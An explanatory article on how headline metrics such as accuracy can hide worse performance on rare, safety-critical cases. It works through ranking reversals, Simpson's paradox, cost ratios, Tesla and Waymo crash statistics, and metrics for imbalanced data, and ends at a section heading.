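# Aggregate scores that hide reversals on safety-critical cases

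## What does a headline score measure, and what can it miss?

People usually rank predictive models and other AI systems by a headline score, a single number averaged or pooled over all the cases in a test, such as the share of correct answers. This makes models easy to compare, but the score normally gives every case the same weight, even though some errors usually do more harm than others. A telephone triage program that refers a healthy caller to a nurse wastes some of the nurse's time, but if it tells a caller with a heart attack to wait until morning, the caller may die. If the cases where errors do the most harm are also rare, a model can handle them worse than another model does and still have the higher score.

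A *slice* is a defined subset of the test cases, such as emergencies or night-time driving. A *safety-critical slice* is a slice, usually small, where errors cause much more harm than elsewhere. A *ranking reversal* occurs when model A beats model B on the headline score but B beats A on the slice.

### The two-by-two table and the metrics built on it

Many consequential tasks end in a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to sound an alarm or refer a patient. If testers know the truth about each case, they can sort every decision into one of four categories. A true positive (TP) is a real event that the model flags, and a false negative (FN) is a real event that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a harmless case that the model flags, and a true negative (TN) is a harmless case that it does not flag.

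Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, filled in such a table for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. Their data covered 894 women, of whom 434 had a malignant tumour. ADNEX produces a probability, so its users must choose a threshold above which a patient counts as high-risk. At the commonly recommended threshold of 10%, the counts were these:

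| | Malignant | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 414 (TP) | 164 (FP) | 578 |
| Not flagged | 20 (FN) | 296 (TN) | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

Most of the metrics in common use are ratios of these cells.

| Metric | How to compute it | What it answers | ADNEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all cases | What share of all decisions were right? | 79% |
| Recall (sensitivity, true-positive rate) | TP / (TP + FN) | Of the real events, how many did the model catch? | 95% |
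| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Of the harmless cases, how many did it flag? | 36% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | When the model raises an alarm, how often is it right? | 72% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | Are precision and recall both high? | 0.82 |
| AUROC | Area under the curve of recall against false-positive rate | How often does a random positive case get a higher score than a random negative one? | 0.91 |
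| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall | How well does precision hold up as the model catches more of the events? | 0.89 |

The first five rows describe ADNEX at one *operating point*, meaning one threshold and the recall and false-positive rate it gives. A lower threshold would catch more cancers and flag more benign tumours. AUROC and AUPRC cover all possible thresholds and depend only on the order in which the model ranks the cases. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would therefore not change the AUROC. No woman's estimate could then exceed 1%, so the model would miss every cancer at the 10% threshold, but its AUROC would still be 0.91.

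Precision also depends heavily on *prevalence*, the share of cases in the rare class. A footnote in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000, for which even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose the test has 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Among a million people, it flags 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 who are healthy. Its precision is about 1%, although it classifies 99% of each group correctly.

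### The model that never raises an alarm

Accuracy can also be misleading when events are rare. If 100 of 10,000 cases are real events, a model that never raises an alarm classifies the 9,900 harmless cases correctly and misses every event, so it has 99% accuracy and zero recall. The accuracy of such a model is one minus the prevalence, so it rises as events become rarer. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, describes the same problem in screening for rare conditions, where a model that puts every patient in the majority class has high accuracy but no clinical value.

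An early example is the set of tornado forecasts that J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, made in the spring of 1884. He forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts were favourable for tornadoes, usually for periods of eight hours. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools the results of his 2,803 forecasts, of which 100 were for tornadoes. Tornadoes followed 28 of those 100 and also occurred on 23 occasions when Finley had forecast none. His other 2,680 forecasts of no tornado were correct, so his overall accuracy was 96.6%.

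Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that the method contained a "serious fallacy". It treated forecasts of tornadoes and of no tornadoes as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare. Anyone who forecast "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions, without looking at a weather map, would have been right 98.2% of the time. This is a ranking reversal in the sense used here, because the constant forecast beats Finley on the headline score but predicts none of the 51 occasions when a tornado came, whereas Finley predicted 28.

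The philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure that November, recall minus false-positive rate. By this measure Finley scores 0.523 and the constant forecast scores zero. Peirce also gave a formula for the average profit per prediction, which Murphy considers quite possibly the first mathematical treatment of the value of a weather forecast. A century later, Provost, Fawcett and Kohavi (1998) made a similar argument for machine learning in *The Case Against Accuracy Estimation for Comparing Induction Algorithms*. They tested standard algorithms on standard benchmark data and concluded that comparisons by accuracy were open to serious doubt.

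People are unlikely to deploy a model that never raises an alarm, and its recall of zero makes the problem easy to spot. It is harder to choose between two models that both look competent.

### Two competent models

Suppose a test contains 9,900 routine cases and 100 emergencies. Model A is right on 98% of the routine cases and 50% of the emergencies. Model B is right on 96% of the routine cases and 90% of the emergencies.

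| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cases right (of 9,900) | 9,702 | 9,504 |
| False alarms | 198 | 396 |
| Emergencies caught (of 100) | 50 | 90 |
| Emergencies missed | 50 | 10 |
| Headline accuracy | 97.52% | 95.94% |

Model A's headline accuracy is 1.58 percentage points higher than Model B's, but A misses five times as many emergencies. The silent model from the previous example would score higher than both, at 99%. Accuracy therefore ranks the silent model first, A second and B third, the reverse of their order by emergencies caught (none, 50 and 90).

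The general condition follows from the way accuracy averages. Write *p* for the slice's share of the test cases. Overall accuracy is accuracy on the routine cases times (1 − *p*), plus accuracy on the slice times *p*. Subtract B's total from A's, and A comes out ahead whenever

(1 − *p*) × (A's lead on routine cases) > *p* × (B's lead on the slice).

In the example, the left side is 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 points and the right side is 0.01 × 40 = 0.40 points, so A wins by 1.58 points.

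When emergencies are 1% of the cases, each point of lead on routine cases counts as much as 99 points on emergencies. A leads by two points on routine cases, so B would need a 198-point lead on emergencies to tie, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Even if B caught every emergency and A caught none, A would still have the higher overall score. At this prevalence, any routine lead above about 1.01 points decides the ranking, regardless of the results on emergencies.

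The ranking also depends on the share of emergencies in the test set. If that share rises while both models stay the same, their headline scores become equal when emergencies make up 1 case in 21, or about 4.8%. Above that share, B has the higher accuracy. Two laboratories could test the same two models correctly and publish opposite rankings because one test set had a larger share of emergencies.

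The same condition holds for any *decomposable metric*, one whose overall value is the average of its values on the slices, weighted by the number of cases in each. When the condition holds, each model is better on one part of the test. This differs from Simpson's paradox, in which one option is better in every subgroup but worse when the subgroups are pooled.

### When the lower-scoring model is the better choice

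A ranking reversal does not prove that the model with the higher headline score is the wrong one to use. B catches 40 more emergencies than A but raises 198 more false alarms, so the choice between them depends on how much harm a missed emergency does compared with a false alarm.

If a false alarm carries a penalty of 1 and a missed emergency a penalty of *c*, A's errors total 198 + 50*c* and B's total 396 + 10*c*. B has the lower total when 40*c* exceeds 198, that is, when a missed emergency is more than 4.95 times as bad as a false alarm. Accuracy treats the two errors as equally bad, which sets *c* to 1. The break-even value of 4.95 is also the ratio of the two sides of the weighting condition, 1.98 to 0.40. The larger that ratio, the worse a missed emergency must be, relative to a false alarm, for B to be the better choice.

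The comparison should also include the silent model, because an organisation can always choose to use no model. Its errors cost 100*c*. It has the lowest cost of the three when the cost ratio is below 3.96, and model B has the lowest when the ratio is above 4.95. Model A, which beats B on the headline score, is the best choice only between those two ratios.

Realistic ratios of benefit to harm fall on both sides of the point where the better model changes from A to B. Van Calster and colleagues explain that a decision threshold implies such a ratio. For example, a surgeon who operates on everyone with at least a 10% chance of malignancy accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each needed one, and so treats the benefit of a needed operation as nine times the harm of an unnecessary one. Clinicians from different countries put the reasonable range of thresholds for ADNEX between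 5% and 40%, which correspond to 19 and 1.5 false positives per true positive. In the running example, B is better at a ratio of nine or 19, but at 1.5 A beats B, and flagging no cases beats both. Specialists can thus disagree by enough to change which model they should buy. Net benefit turns this reasoning into a score by deducting false positives, weighted by their relative harm.

For Finley's tornado forecasts the break-even ratio is lower. They produced 72 false alarms and 28 catches that the constant forecast would not have produced, so they were worth having if a missed tornado did more than about 2.6 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet. But according to the National Weather Service's *The Start of Tornado Forecasts*, Finley's superior, General William B. Hazen, ended tornado forecasting in 1887 because he believed the predictions would eventually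 do more harm than the tornadoes.

The calculation makes two simplifications. It weights every false alarm equally, though the four-hundredth may do more harm than the fourth if staff have stopped responding by then. It also assumes each model's threshold is fixed. A lower threshold would let A catch more emergencies but also raise more false alarms, and A might then match or beat B. A buyer who can change the thresholds should do so before choosing.

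### What makes a slice safety-critical

The comparison depends entirely on *c*, and Article 7 of the European Union's AI Act provides a useful list of factors that increase *c*. The article allows the European Commission to add new uses of AI to the law's high-risk list when they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, and it sets out the factors for the Commission to weigh. These factors concern whole systems, but they also apply well to groups of cases within a single test.

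Severity is the most obvious thing a headline score can miss. The EU AI Act treats risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Risk levels*. Accuracy reflects only how often errors occur. Model A's 50 missed emergencies lower its score by half a percentage point, and 50 needless calls to a nurse would lower it by the same amount. Article 7's criteria also cover the intensity of a harm, how many people it can reach, and whether it falls disproportionately on a particular group.

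Irreversibility matters because many errors do little harm only if somebody can correct them. A nurse can correct a false alarm within minutes by calling back, but a missed emergency may be impossible to correct. Under Article 7, an outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights does not count as easily reversible, whatever technical remedies exist.

The remaining factors in the same article are whether the people affected can reasonably opt out of the system's decision, and whether they are vulnerable or in a weaker position than whoever is using it. In the running example, false alarms mostly burden the staff and budget of the organisation that chose the model, while missed emergencies harm patients who had no part in the choice, so an organisation that estimates *c* from its own expenses will probably set it too low.

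### Why these cases are scarce in test data

Test sets usually resemble ordinary use, in which safety-critical cases are rare. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.05% of messages to ChatGPT contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and that 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A random sample of 10,000 messages would include about five of the first kind and one of the second. Failing on all six would lower a model's score by only 0.06 percentage points. Yet OpenAI also estimated that 0.15% of weekly users, or 1,500 in every million, had conversations that explicitly indicated possible suicidal planning or intent.

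OpenAI responded by testing these conversations separately. It assembled more than 1,000 conversations about self-harm and suicide, chosen because they were likely to draw out bad answers. Its automated graders found that an updated GPT-5 model complied with the desired behaviour in 91% of them, against 77% for the previous version. OpenAI cautions that error rates on these cases do not represent ordinary traffic. Even if the whole 14-point gain carried over, it would raise a score computed over all messages by only 0.007 points, too little to notice on a leaderboard.

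The imbalance is more extreme in driving. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, report that in safety-critical perception tasks, such as recognising unusual objects on the road, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one. The usual techniques for rebalancing data handle ratios of up to about a thousand to one. Under the weighting condition, at a million to one, a lead of 0.0001 percentage points on ordinary cases can outweigh any result on the rare ones. Testing on public roads does not solve the problem either, since Liu and Feng estimate that evaluating a vehicle's safety takes hundreds of millions of miles. An earlier version of their argument, *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), extends it to medical diagnosis and aerospace.

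Rarity affects training as well as testing, which is one reason to expect models to be weak on rare cases. A neural network learns by repeatedly adjusting its parameters in a direction, the gradient, estimated from batches of examples. Liu and Feng consider the case in which only rare events carry useful information about the gradient and ordinary examples add noise. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that when the rare events have a probability of one in a million, the usual estimate has at least a million times the variance of one that uses only those events. They add that the problem gets worse as vehicles get safer, because safer vehicles get into fewer dangerous situations and developers have fewer examples to learn from.

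## When does pooling results reverse a comparison?

Scientific American's *How a statistical paradox can make research findings fall apart* illustrates Simpson's paradox with COVID deaths in Italy and China. In the data researchers compared, the disease was almost twice as deadly in Italy overall, yet in every age group Italian patients were more likely to survive than Chinese patients.

In Simpson's paradox, one model does better than another in every subgroup but worse in the pooled results. This differs from an ordinary ranking reversal, such as the one between models A and B on emergencies, where each model does better in some subgroups.

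Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay (2021), in *Simpson's Paradox*, specify which results count as the paradox when there are two subgroups. One option can beat, tie with or lose to the other in each subgroup and in the pooled data, which gives 27 combinations. Four meet their definition. In two of them the pooled result contradicts both subgroups, and in the other two the subgroups agree but the pooled result is a tie. The definition excludes ordinary ranking reversals, in which each option wins one subgroup.

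Graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s are the best-known example, but they do not fully meet the strict definition. Berkeley admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. According to Scientific American, women did better in four of the six largest departments, and their overall rate was lower because they tended to apply to departments that rejected more people. To meet the definition, women would have had to do better in every department.

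### Why two models on one test set are usually safe

Suppose two models face the same test cases, which fall into *K* slices. Write *w*₁ for the first slice's share of the cases and *a*₁ and *b*₁ for the two models' scores on it, and so on for the other slices. If the metric is decomposable, subtracting B's overall score from A's gives

A's overall lead = *w*₁(*a*₁ − *b*₁) + *w*₂(*a*₂ − *b*₂) + … + *w*ₖ(*a*ₖ − *b*ₖ), with *k* = *K*.

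If A leads on every slice, every term is positive, so the sum is positive and A leads overall. This rules out Simpson's paradox. An ordinary reversal, where A leads overall but trails on one slice, is still possible because one term can be negative while the sum stays positive.

The proof works for any weights that are the same for both models. For example, overall recall weights each slice by its number of real events. The test set fixes that number, so recall cannot produce the paradox on a shared test set either.

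Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove a matching result for two subgroups. The paradox requires the two options to have different numbers of cases in at least one subgroup, and each option's success rate to differ between the subgroups. The Italian and Chinese patients must therefore have differed in age, and the death rate must have varied with age. These conditions are not sufficient. *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) cites a calculation that the paradox occurs in about 2% of all possible tables with two options, two outcomes and two subgroups.

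A developer who compares two models' accuracy on the same test set can rule out Simpson's paradox. The paradox can occur when the models are scored on different cases, as when two hospitals report results from their own patients, or when testers score only the questions each model chose to answer. It can also occur on a shared test set if the metric is not an average of per-case scores.

### Two fleets on different roads

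Crash rates are a common source of the problem because people choose where to use a driving system. Consider two invented fleets:

| | Highway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | Share of miles on highways | Pooled crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assisted driving | 1.1 | 3.3 | 90% | 1.32 |
| Manual driving | 1.0 | 3.0 | 40% | 2.20 |

Assisted driving has a 10% higher crash rate than manual driving on both kinds of road, but its pooled rate is 40% lower. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 3.3 = 1.32 for assisted driving and 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 3.0 = 2.20 for manual driving.

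Comparing both fleets on the same mix of roads separates the effect of the system from the effect of the roads. With 40% of its miles on highways, assisted driving would have 2.42 crashes per million miles, 0.22 more than manual driving. Raising the highway share to 90% lowers its rate by 1.10, a drop due entirely to where people drove. The two effects add up to the observed difference of −0.88.

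A smaller difference between the mixes can also reverse the comparison. If 40% of manual miles are on highways, assisted driving has the lower pooled rate once more than half of its miles are on highways.

Assisted driving comes out 10% worse under any shared mix of roads because it is 10% worse on each kind of road. In real comparisons, the percentage difference usually varies by road, so the size of the adjusted difference depends on the mix the analyst chooses. If assisted driving is better on some kinds of road and worse on others, that choice can also determine whether it comes out better or worse overall.

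### Tesla's crash rates

In 2018 Tesla began publishing quarterly figures for average miles between crashes, with separate figures for cars using Autopilot and cars driven manually. Autopilot steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) examined the figures for July 2018 to March 2021. On average, cars on Autopilot had 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

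But drivers used Autopilot mostly on fast roads. In an MIT study of 28 cars, 93% of Autopilot miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 miles per hour, compared with 30% of manual miles. Tesla did not publish crash rates by road type, so Goodall used a ratio from a national study that recorded 3,500 people driving their own cars. Those drivers had 2.01 times as many crashes per mile off freeways as on them.

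Goodall assumed the same ratio held for Teslas in both modes, and calculated what each crash rate would be with 28% of miles on freeways, the share in the national study. For the first quarter of 2021, this raised the Autopilot rate from 23.9 to 38.6 crashes per 100 million miles. The manual rate barely changed, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its road mix was already close to the national one. Over all 11 quarters, Autopilot's average advantage shrank from 43% to 10%.

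In two of those quarters, the second and fourth of 2019, Autopilot had the higher adjusted rate. Goodall applied the same road ratio to both modes, so Autopilot's rate would also be higher on each type of road. If that ratio holds for both modes, the published figures for those two quarters were instances of Simpson's paradox. But Goodall had no Tesla crash counts by road type, so this is an inference from a borrowed ratio.

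Adjusting for the age of Tesla owners raised the estimated crash rates by a further 11%. Fewer than 1% of owners were aged 16 to 24, compared with 12% of licensed US drivers, and that age group crashes most. The adjustment matters mainly for comparing Teslas with other cars, which Goodall could not do directly because it was unclear how severe a crash had to be for Tesla to count it.

The 10% figure is uncertain. The split of miles between road types came from a small group of cars, many of them driven around Boston in early 2018, and some roads with a 55-mile-per-hour limit are not freeways. Goodall also had to assume that cars on the same type of road faced the same risk. But drivers often switch Autopilot off to change lanes or prepare for an exit, so even its freeway miles may be easier than average, in which case the adjusted comparison still overstates Autopilot's safety.

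Tesla later revised the data behind these calculations, rewriting its past reports in January 2023 to put all driving without Autopilot into one category (Goodall, *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, 2023). Over the same 11 quarters, this category averaged 71.3 crashes per 100 million miles. The original averages were 48.7 with active safety features and 69.7 without them.

A pooled rate must lie between the rates of its parts, but in most quarters the new rate was higher than both old rates. Goodall attributes this to Tesla's reclassification of crashes. Tesla said it had removed duplicate records and events in which no airbag or other restraint deployed. On the revised averages, Autopilot's crash rate was 62% below that of its comparison group, compared with 43% before the revision, mostly because the comparison group had changed.

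Tesla now reports on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which also handles city streets but still requires an attentive driver. Its headline figures in early 2026, which combined all roads, were one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 2.2 million miles of manual driving with active safety features, as the news site Teslarati (2026) reported. A major collision is one in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys. Tesla's *Article 39* submission for approval in Europe divides the North American figures for January to October 2025 by road class.

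| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads, each with its own mix | | | 0.200 | 0.507 |
| All roads, both with the manual mix | | | 0.262 | 0.507 |

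The last two rows are calculated from Tesla's counts. The pooled rate is 61% lower with FSD, or 48% lower when the road mix is the same. Part of the pooled difference therefore comes from the choice of roads, but FSD has the lower rate on every class of road, so there is no reversal.

Tesla's results do not establish whether FSD makes driving safer. The company acknowledges that it could not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and describes its results as associations rather than causal estimates. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the vehicle-safety researcher Phil Koopman (2025) calls Tesla's separation of highway driving "a good start" but finds its definition of a highway unclear. Koopman also expects drivers to use FSD on easier miles, and concludes that FSD might prove either safer or less safe in a like-for-like comparison.

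Another weakness of Tesla's comparison with the average US driver is that it cannot show whether FSD does worse than other drivers on one type of road. Government data do not match Tesla's road categories, so Tesla splits the national crash rate between highway and other driving in the proportions found in its own manually driven fleet. The split therefore provides no evidence about where other drivers crash.

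A changing mix of roads can also distort a system's record over time. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a blog post by a critic of Tesla, notes that non-highway driving rose from 36% of FSD miles in the company's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. If the collision rate on each type of road stayed at its 2025 value in the table, this shift alone would raise the pooled rate by about 7%. Motorhead also reports that airbag crashes in January to September rose by 186% off highways and by 160% on them, and argues that crashes have grown faster than miles. To separate a decline in safety from a change in the mix of roads, an analyst would need the miles driven on each type of road over the same months.

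### Metrics that do not decompose

Two models can also show Simpson's paradox on identical test cases. Precision allows it because its denominator is the number of cases that a model flags, which differs between models. Suppose two models flag cases in two wards of a hospital:

| | Ward 1: correct / flagged | Ward 2: correct / flagged | Both wards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 9 / 10 (90%) | 45 / 90 (50%) | 54 / 100 (54%) |
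| Model B | 72 / 90 (80%) | 4 / 10 (40%) | 76 / 100 (76%) |

Model A is more precise in each ward but much less precise overall, because it raises most of its alarms in the ward where both models have lower precision.

A comparison of AUROCs can also reverse because the pooled AUROC depends on pairs of one positive and one negative case, including pairs whose cases come from different slices. An AUROC for each slice leaves those mixed pairs out.

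Take two slices of equal size, each with the same number of positives and negatives. In the first slice, model A gives every negative a score of 0.1 and every positive 0.2. In the second, it gives negatives 0.8 and positives 0.9. It separates the classes perfectly within each slice, but its scores in the second slice are all much higher. The pooled test contains four equally common kinds of pair:

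| Positive case from | Negative case from | Model A's scores | Correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slice 1 | Slice 1 | 0.2 and 0.1 | Yes |
| Slice 2 | Slice 2 | 0.9 and 0.8 | Yes |
| Slice 2 | Slice 1 | 0.9 and 0.1 | Yes |
| Slice 1 | Slice 2 | 0.2 and 0.8 | No |

Model A orders three quarters of the pairs correctly, so its pooled AUROC is 0.75. If model B orders 90% of each kind of pair correctly, its AUROC is 0.90 in each slice and overall. A therefore scores higher than B in both slices, 1.00 to 0.90, but lower on the pooled test. The effect grows with the number of slices. With *K* equal slices, each scored entirely above the one before, a model that is perfect within every slice has a pooled AUROC of (*K* + 1)/(2*K*), which is 0.55 for ten slices.

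Both figures are correct, but they describe different ways of using the model. If a hospital can set a separate threshold for each slice, 0.15 for the first and 0.85 for the second, model A makes no errors. With a single threshold, A can catch all the positives in the first slice only by flagging every negative in the second. The pooled AUROC reflects this, and a hospital that needs a single threshold may well be better off with B.

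A pooled AUROC can also overstate how well a model separates positives from negatives within each slice. Suppose that two slices are the same size, and that 10% of cases are positive in one and 90% in the other. A model that gives every case in the high-prevalence slice one score, and every case in the low-prevalence slice a lower one, has an AUROC of 0.50 within each slice, no better than chance. In the pooled test, 81% of positive-negative pairs combine a positive from the high-prevalence slice with a negative from the low-prevalence one, and the model orders these correctly. Another 18% are ties, which count as half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

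Averaging F1 over individual examples causes trouble because the result can differ from F1 computed over the whole dataset. Yuan and colleagues call this kind of gap, in any metric, "Simpson's bias". Accuracy has no such gap. For yes-or-no decisions, a short calculation gives the size of the gap in F1.

On a single example, F1 can have a zero denominator, so developers add a small constant γ to the top and bottom of the fraction. The score is then 1 if the model is right, whether the example is positive or negative, and γ/(1 + γ) if it is wrong. The average over all examples is

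1 − (error rate)/(1 + γ).

For any positive γ, this average depends only on accuracy and rises with it. Training a model to improve the average therefore means training for accuracy, which removes any benefit of choosing F1 for imbalanced data. When events are rare, a model that never raises an alarm scores close to one on this average, although its F1 over the whole dataset is zero.

Yuan and colleagues checked how often the two versions disagreed during training. When the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, the versions disagreed about the direction of change at 59 of 115 training steps. In machine translation, with a different metric, they disagreed at 77 of 195 sampled steps. Successive steps change a model only slightly, so these counts do not show how often the versions would rank two finished models differently. Finished models trained on a loss derived from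 the averaged F1 scored lower than those trained on the standard loss, with an F1 of 89.00 against 89.78 on the sentence task and 82.61 against 86.14 on a task of finding names in text.

A correlation across pooled data also may not hold within each group. Martin and Mahoney (2021), in *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, studied about 150 image-recognition models from a 2020 contest to predict how well trained networks would perform on new data. Without using any test data, they calculated two quantities from each network's weights: LogSpectralNorm, which measures the weights' overall scale, and Alpha, which describes the shape of their distribution.

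The contest organisers had trained the models in groups. Networks within a group had the same number of layers and differed only in training settings such as batch size. In every group, a lower Alpha went with higher test accuracy. But when Martin and Mahoney pooled the 54 models from one of the contest's two tasks, combining networks with different numbers of layers, a higher Alpha went with higher accuracy. LogSpectralNorm rose with accuracy within groups but fell as accuracy rose in the pooled data. On the other task, with 96 models, pooling reversed neither trend.

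The reversal here was in a trend across many models rather than a ranking of two, and some of the trends within groups were weak. Even so, a developer who used the pooled Alpha trend to choose training settings for a network of fixed depth would tend to choose the worse ones. Martin and Mahoney suggest Alpha for comparing training settings and LogSpectralNorm for comparing larger design changes, such as changes in depth. A third metric, AlphaHat, combines the two, and its trend did not reverse.

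### Which figures should decide?

When the pooled and separate figures disagree, both can be correct, so we can't decide which to act on from arithmetic alone. In the two-fleet example, assisted driving had fewer crashes per mile overall but more on each kind of road. The choice depends on why the two fleets drove on different roads.

Suppose that people's destinations determine their route, and that they switch the system on whenever they reach a highway. The type of road then affects both whether the system is on and the risk of a crash, but the system does not affect the type of road. The system's pooled crash rate is low because it is used where driving is easier, and the separate rates for each type of road show its effect. If a city driver switched it on, the risk of a crash would rise by 10%.

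The same numbers could also arise because the system changes people's routes. Suppose drivers who would have crossed the city take the highway because assisted driving is more pleasant there. The move to safer roads is then one of the system's effects, and comparing the fleets road by road removes it. If the system causes the whole difference in routes, the pooled rates are the right ones to use, and the system prevents crashes even though it drives slightly worse than people do.

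Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, argues that only causal knowledge can resolve such cases. Yuan and colleagues summarise his explanation of why the paradox surprises people. An option that helps every subgroup must also help on average, as long as the mix of subgroups is the same whichever option is chosen. People assume this condition holds and apply the rule to data in which the mixes differ.

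Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay report Pearl's view that the right answer may come from the pooled figures, the separate ones or neither. They agree that context matters but dispute parts of this view, arguing that one dataset in one setting can justify either set of figures, depending on the question. An insurer predicting next year's claims from people who already use the system needs its pooled rate, provided their routes stay the same, while an engineer who wants to know how well the system drives needs the rate on each road.

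They also point out that in every published example, one of the two sets of figures gives the answer, and they ask whether a case where neither does is only a mathematical curiosity. Tesla's data suggest that such a case can arise in practice. If drivers switch FSD off in heavy rain, both the pooled rates and the rates for each road class compare driving in different weather. An analyst would have to divide the data by weather as well, and Tesla cannot yet do that for its whole fleet.

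More data won't necessarily settle the matter. Sarkar and Bandyopadhyay prove that as results accumulate, a dataset can go from showing the paradox to having its pooled and separate comparisons agree, then to showing the paradox in the opposite direction, and back again without end. An analyst who finds a reversal in a fleet's first-year data should therefore check whether it persists.

### A fair overall comparison can still hide a slice

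Correcting the case mix removes Simpson's paradox, but it does not make an average sensitive to rare failures. Waymo, which operates driverless cars, has worked hard to make its comparisons fair. Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues (2025), all Waymo employees, used police crash reports and mileage data from Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas to calculate human crash rates for several urban areas. They separated freeways from surface streets and divided crashes by type and severity, so analysts can compare automated cars with people driving in similar places. Koopman considers Waymo's human benchmark much more careful than Tesla's, and cites Waymo's claim of 79% fewer crashes with airbag deployment.

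Yet in December 2025 Waymo recalled its driving software because its cars had illegally passed stopped school buses. Passing a bus this way doesn't raise the crash rate unless the car hits someone, and even a few injuries might not change the rate noticeably. Suppose that human drivers have one serious crash per million miles and automated cars have 0.21, a 79% reduction. If one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and automated cars have 100 serious crashes per million of those miles, their overall rate rises only to 0.22, which is still a 78% reduction.

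As Koopman notes, a vehicle with an acceptable overall crash rate can still face a recall if a specific behaviour creates an unreasonable risk, and this has already happened to Tesla's FSD. However, Waymo's school-bus recall does not prove a ranking reversal, because human drivers also pass stopped buses illegally. Showing that Waymo's cars did worse would require the number of violations per encounter for both Waymo and human drivers.

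## Do metrics made for imbalanced data prevent wrong rankings?

When a test has few positive cases, researchers can replace accuracy with several metrics that don't give a high score to a model that never raises an alarm. These metrics are less reliable for choosing between two models that both work, because each has a built-in weighting of missed events against false alarms that isn't based on the harm those errors cause.

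### Balanced accuracy, F1 and the Matthews coefficient

*Balanced accuracy* is the average of recall and the share of negatives that the model classifies correctly. It is Peirce's tornado measure, recall minus false-positive rate, rescaled so that guessing scores 50%. The *Matthews correlation coefficient* is the correlation between the true labels and the model's decisions:

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

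The table below gives both scores and F1 for models A and B from the emergency example. It also includes model C, which catches as many emergencies as A but raises about a quarter as many false alarms.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | No alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught (of 100) | 50 | 90 | 50 | 0 |
| False alarms (of 9,900) | 198 | 396 | 50 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 97.5% | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
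| Balanced accuracy | 74.0% | 93.0% | 74.7% | 50.0% |
| F1 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 by convention |

All three alternatives rank B above A and the silent model last, which corrects the error in the accuracy ranking. But only balanced accuracy ranks B above C. F1 and the Matthews coefficient rank C higher, even though it misses five times as many emergencies as B.

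B catches 40 more emergencies than C and raises 346 more false alarms, or 8.65 for each extra emergency caught. A buyer who accepts nine false alarms per emergency caught, as a surgeon does when using ADNEX at the 10% threshold, should slightly prefer B, while one who accepts only five should prefer C. None of the three scores depends on how many false alarms the buyer accepts.

In balanced accuracy, the weight of a miss relative to a false alarm depends on prevalence. With 100 emergencies and 9,900 harmless cases, one miss lowers recall by 1/100 and one false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,900. Balanced accuracy averages the two, so a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. If emergencies were ten times rarer, a miss would count as much as 999 false alarms, although it would do no more harm than before.

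With F1, the number of extra false alarms worth accepting to catch one more event depends on how good the model already is. F1 equals twice the number of true positives divided by the sum of flagged cases and real events. Catching one more event while adding *k* false alarms therefore raises F1 only if *k* is less than 2/F1 − 1. That limit is 5.5 false alarms for model B, 3 for model C, and 1.5 for a model with an F1 of 0.80. A team that tunes its model for F1 will accept fewer false alarms per extra catch as the model improves.

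Unlike F1, the Matthews coefficient takes true negatives into account. But when harmless cases vastly outnumber events, it is close to the square root of precision times recall (for model B, this approximation gives 0.41 and the exact value is 0.40), so it tends to rank models much as F1 does. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that researchers generally regard the coefficient as more robust to imbalance than many other metrics, but that its dependence on a threshold can make it less stable when the imbalance is extreme.

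### A constant answer that beats five real models

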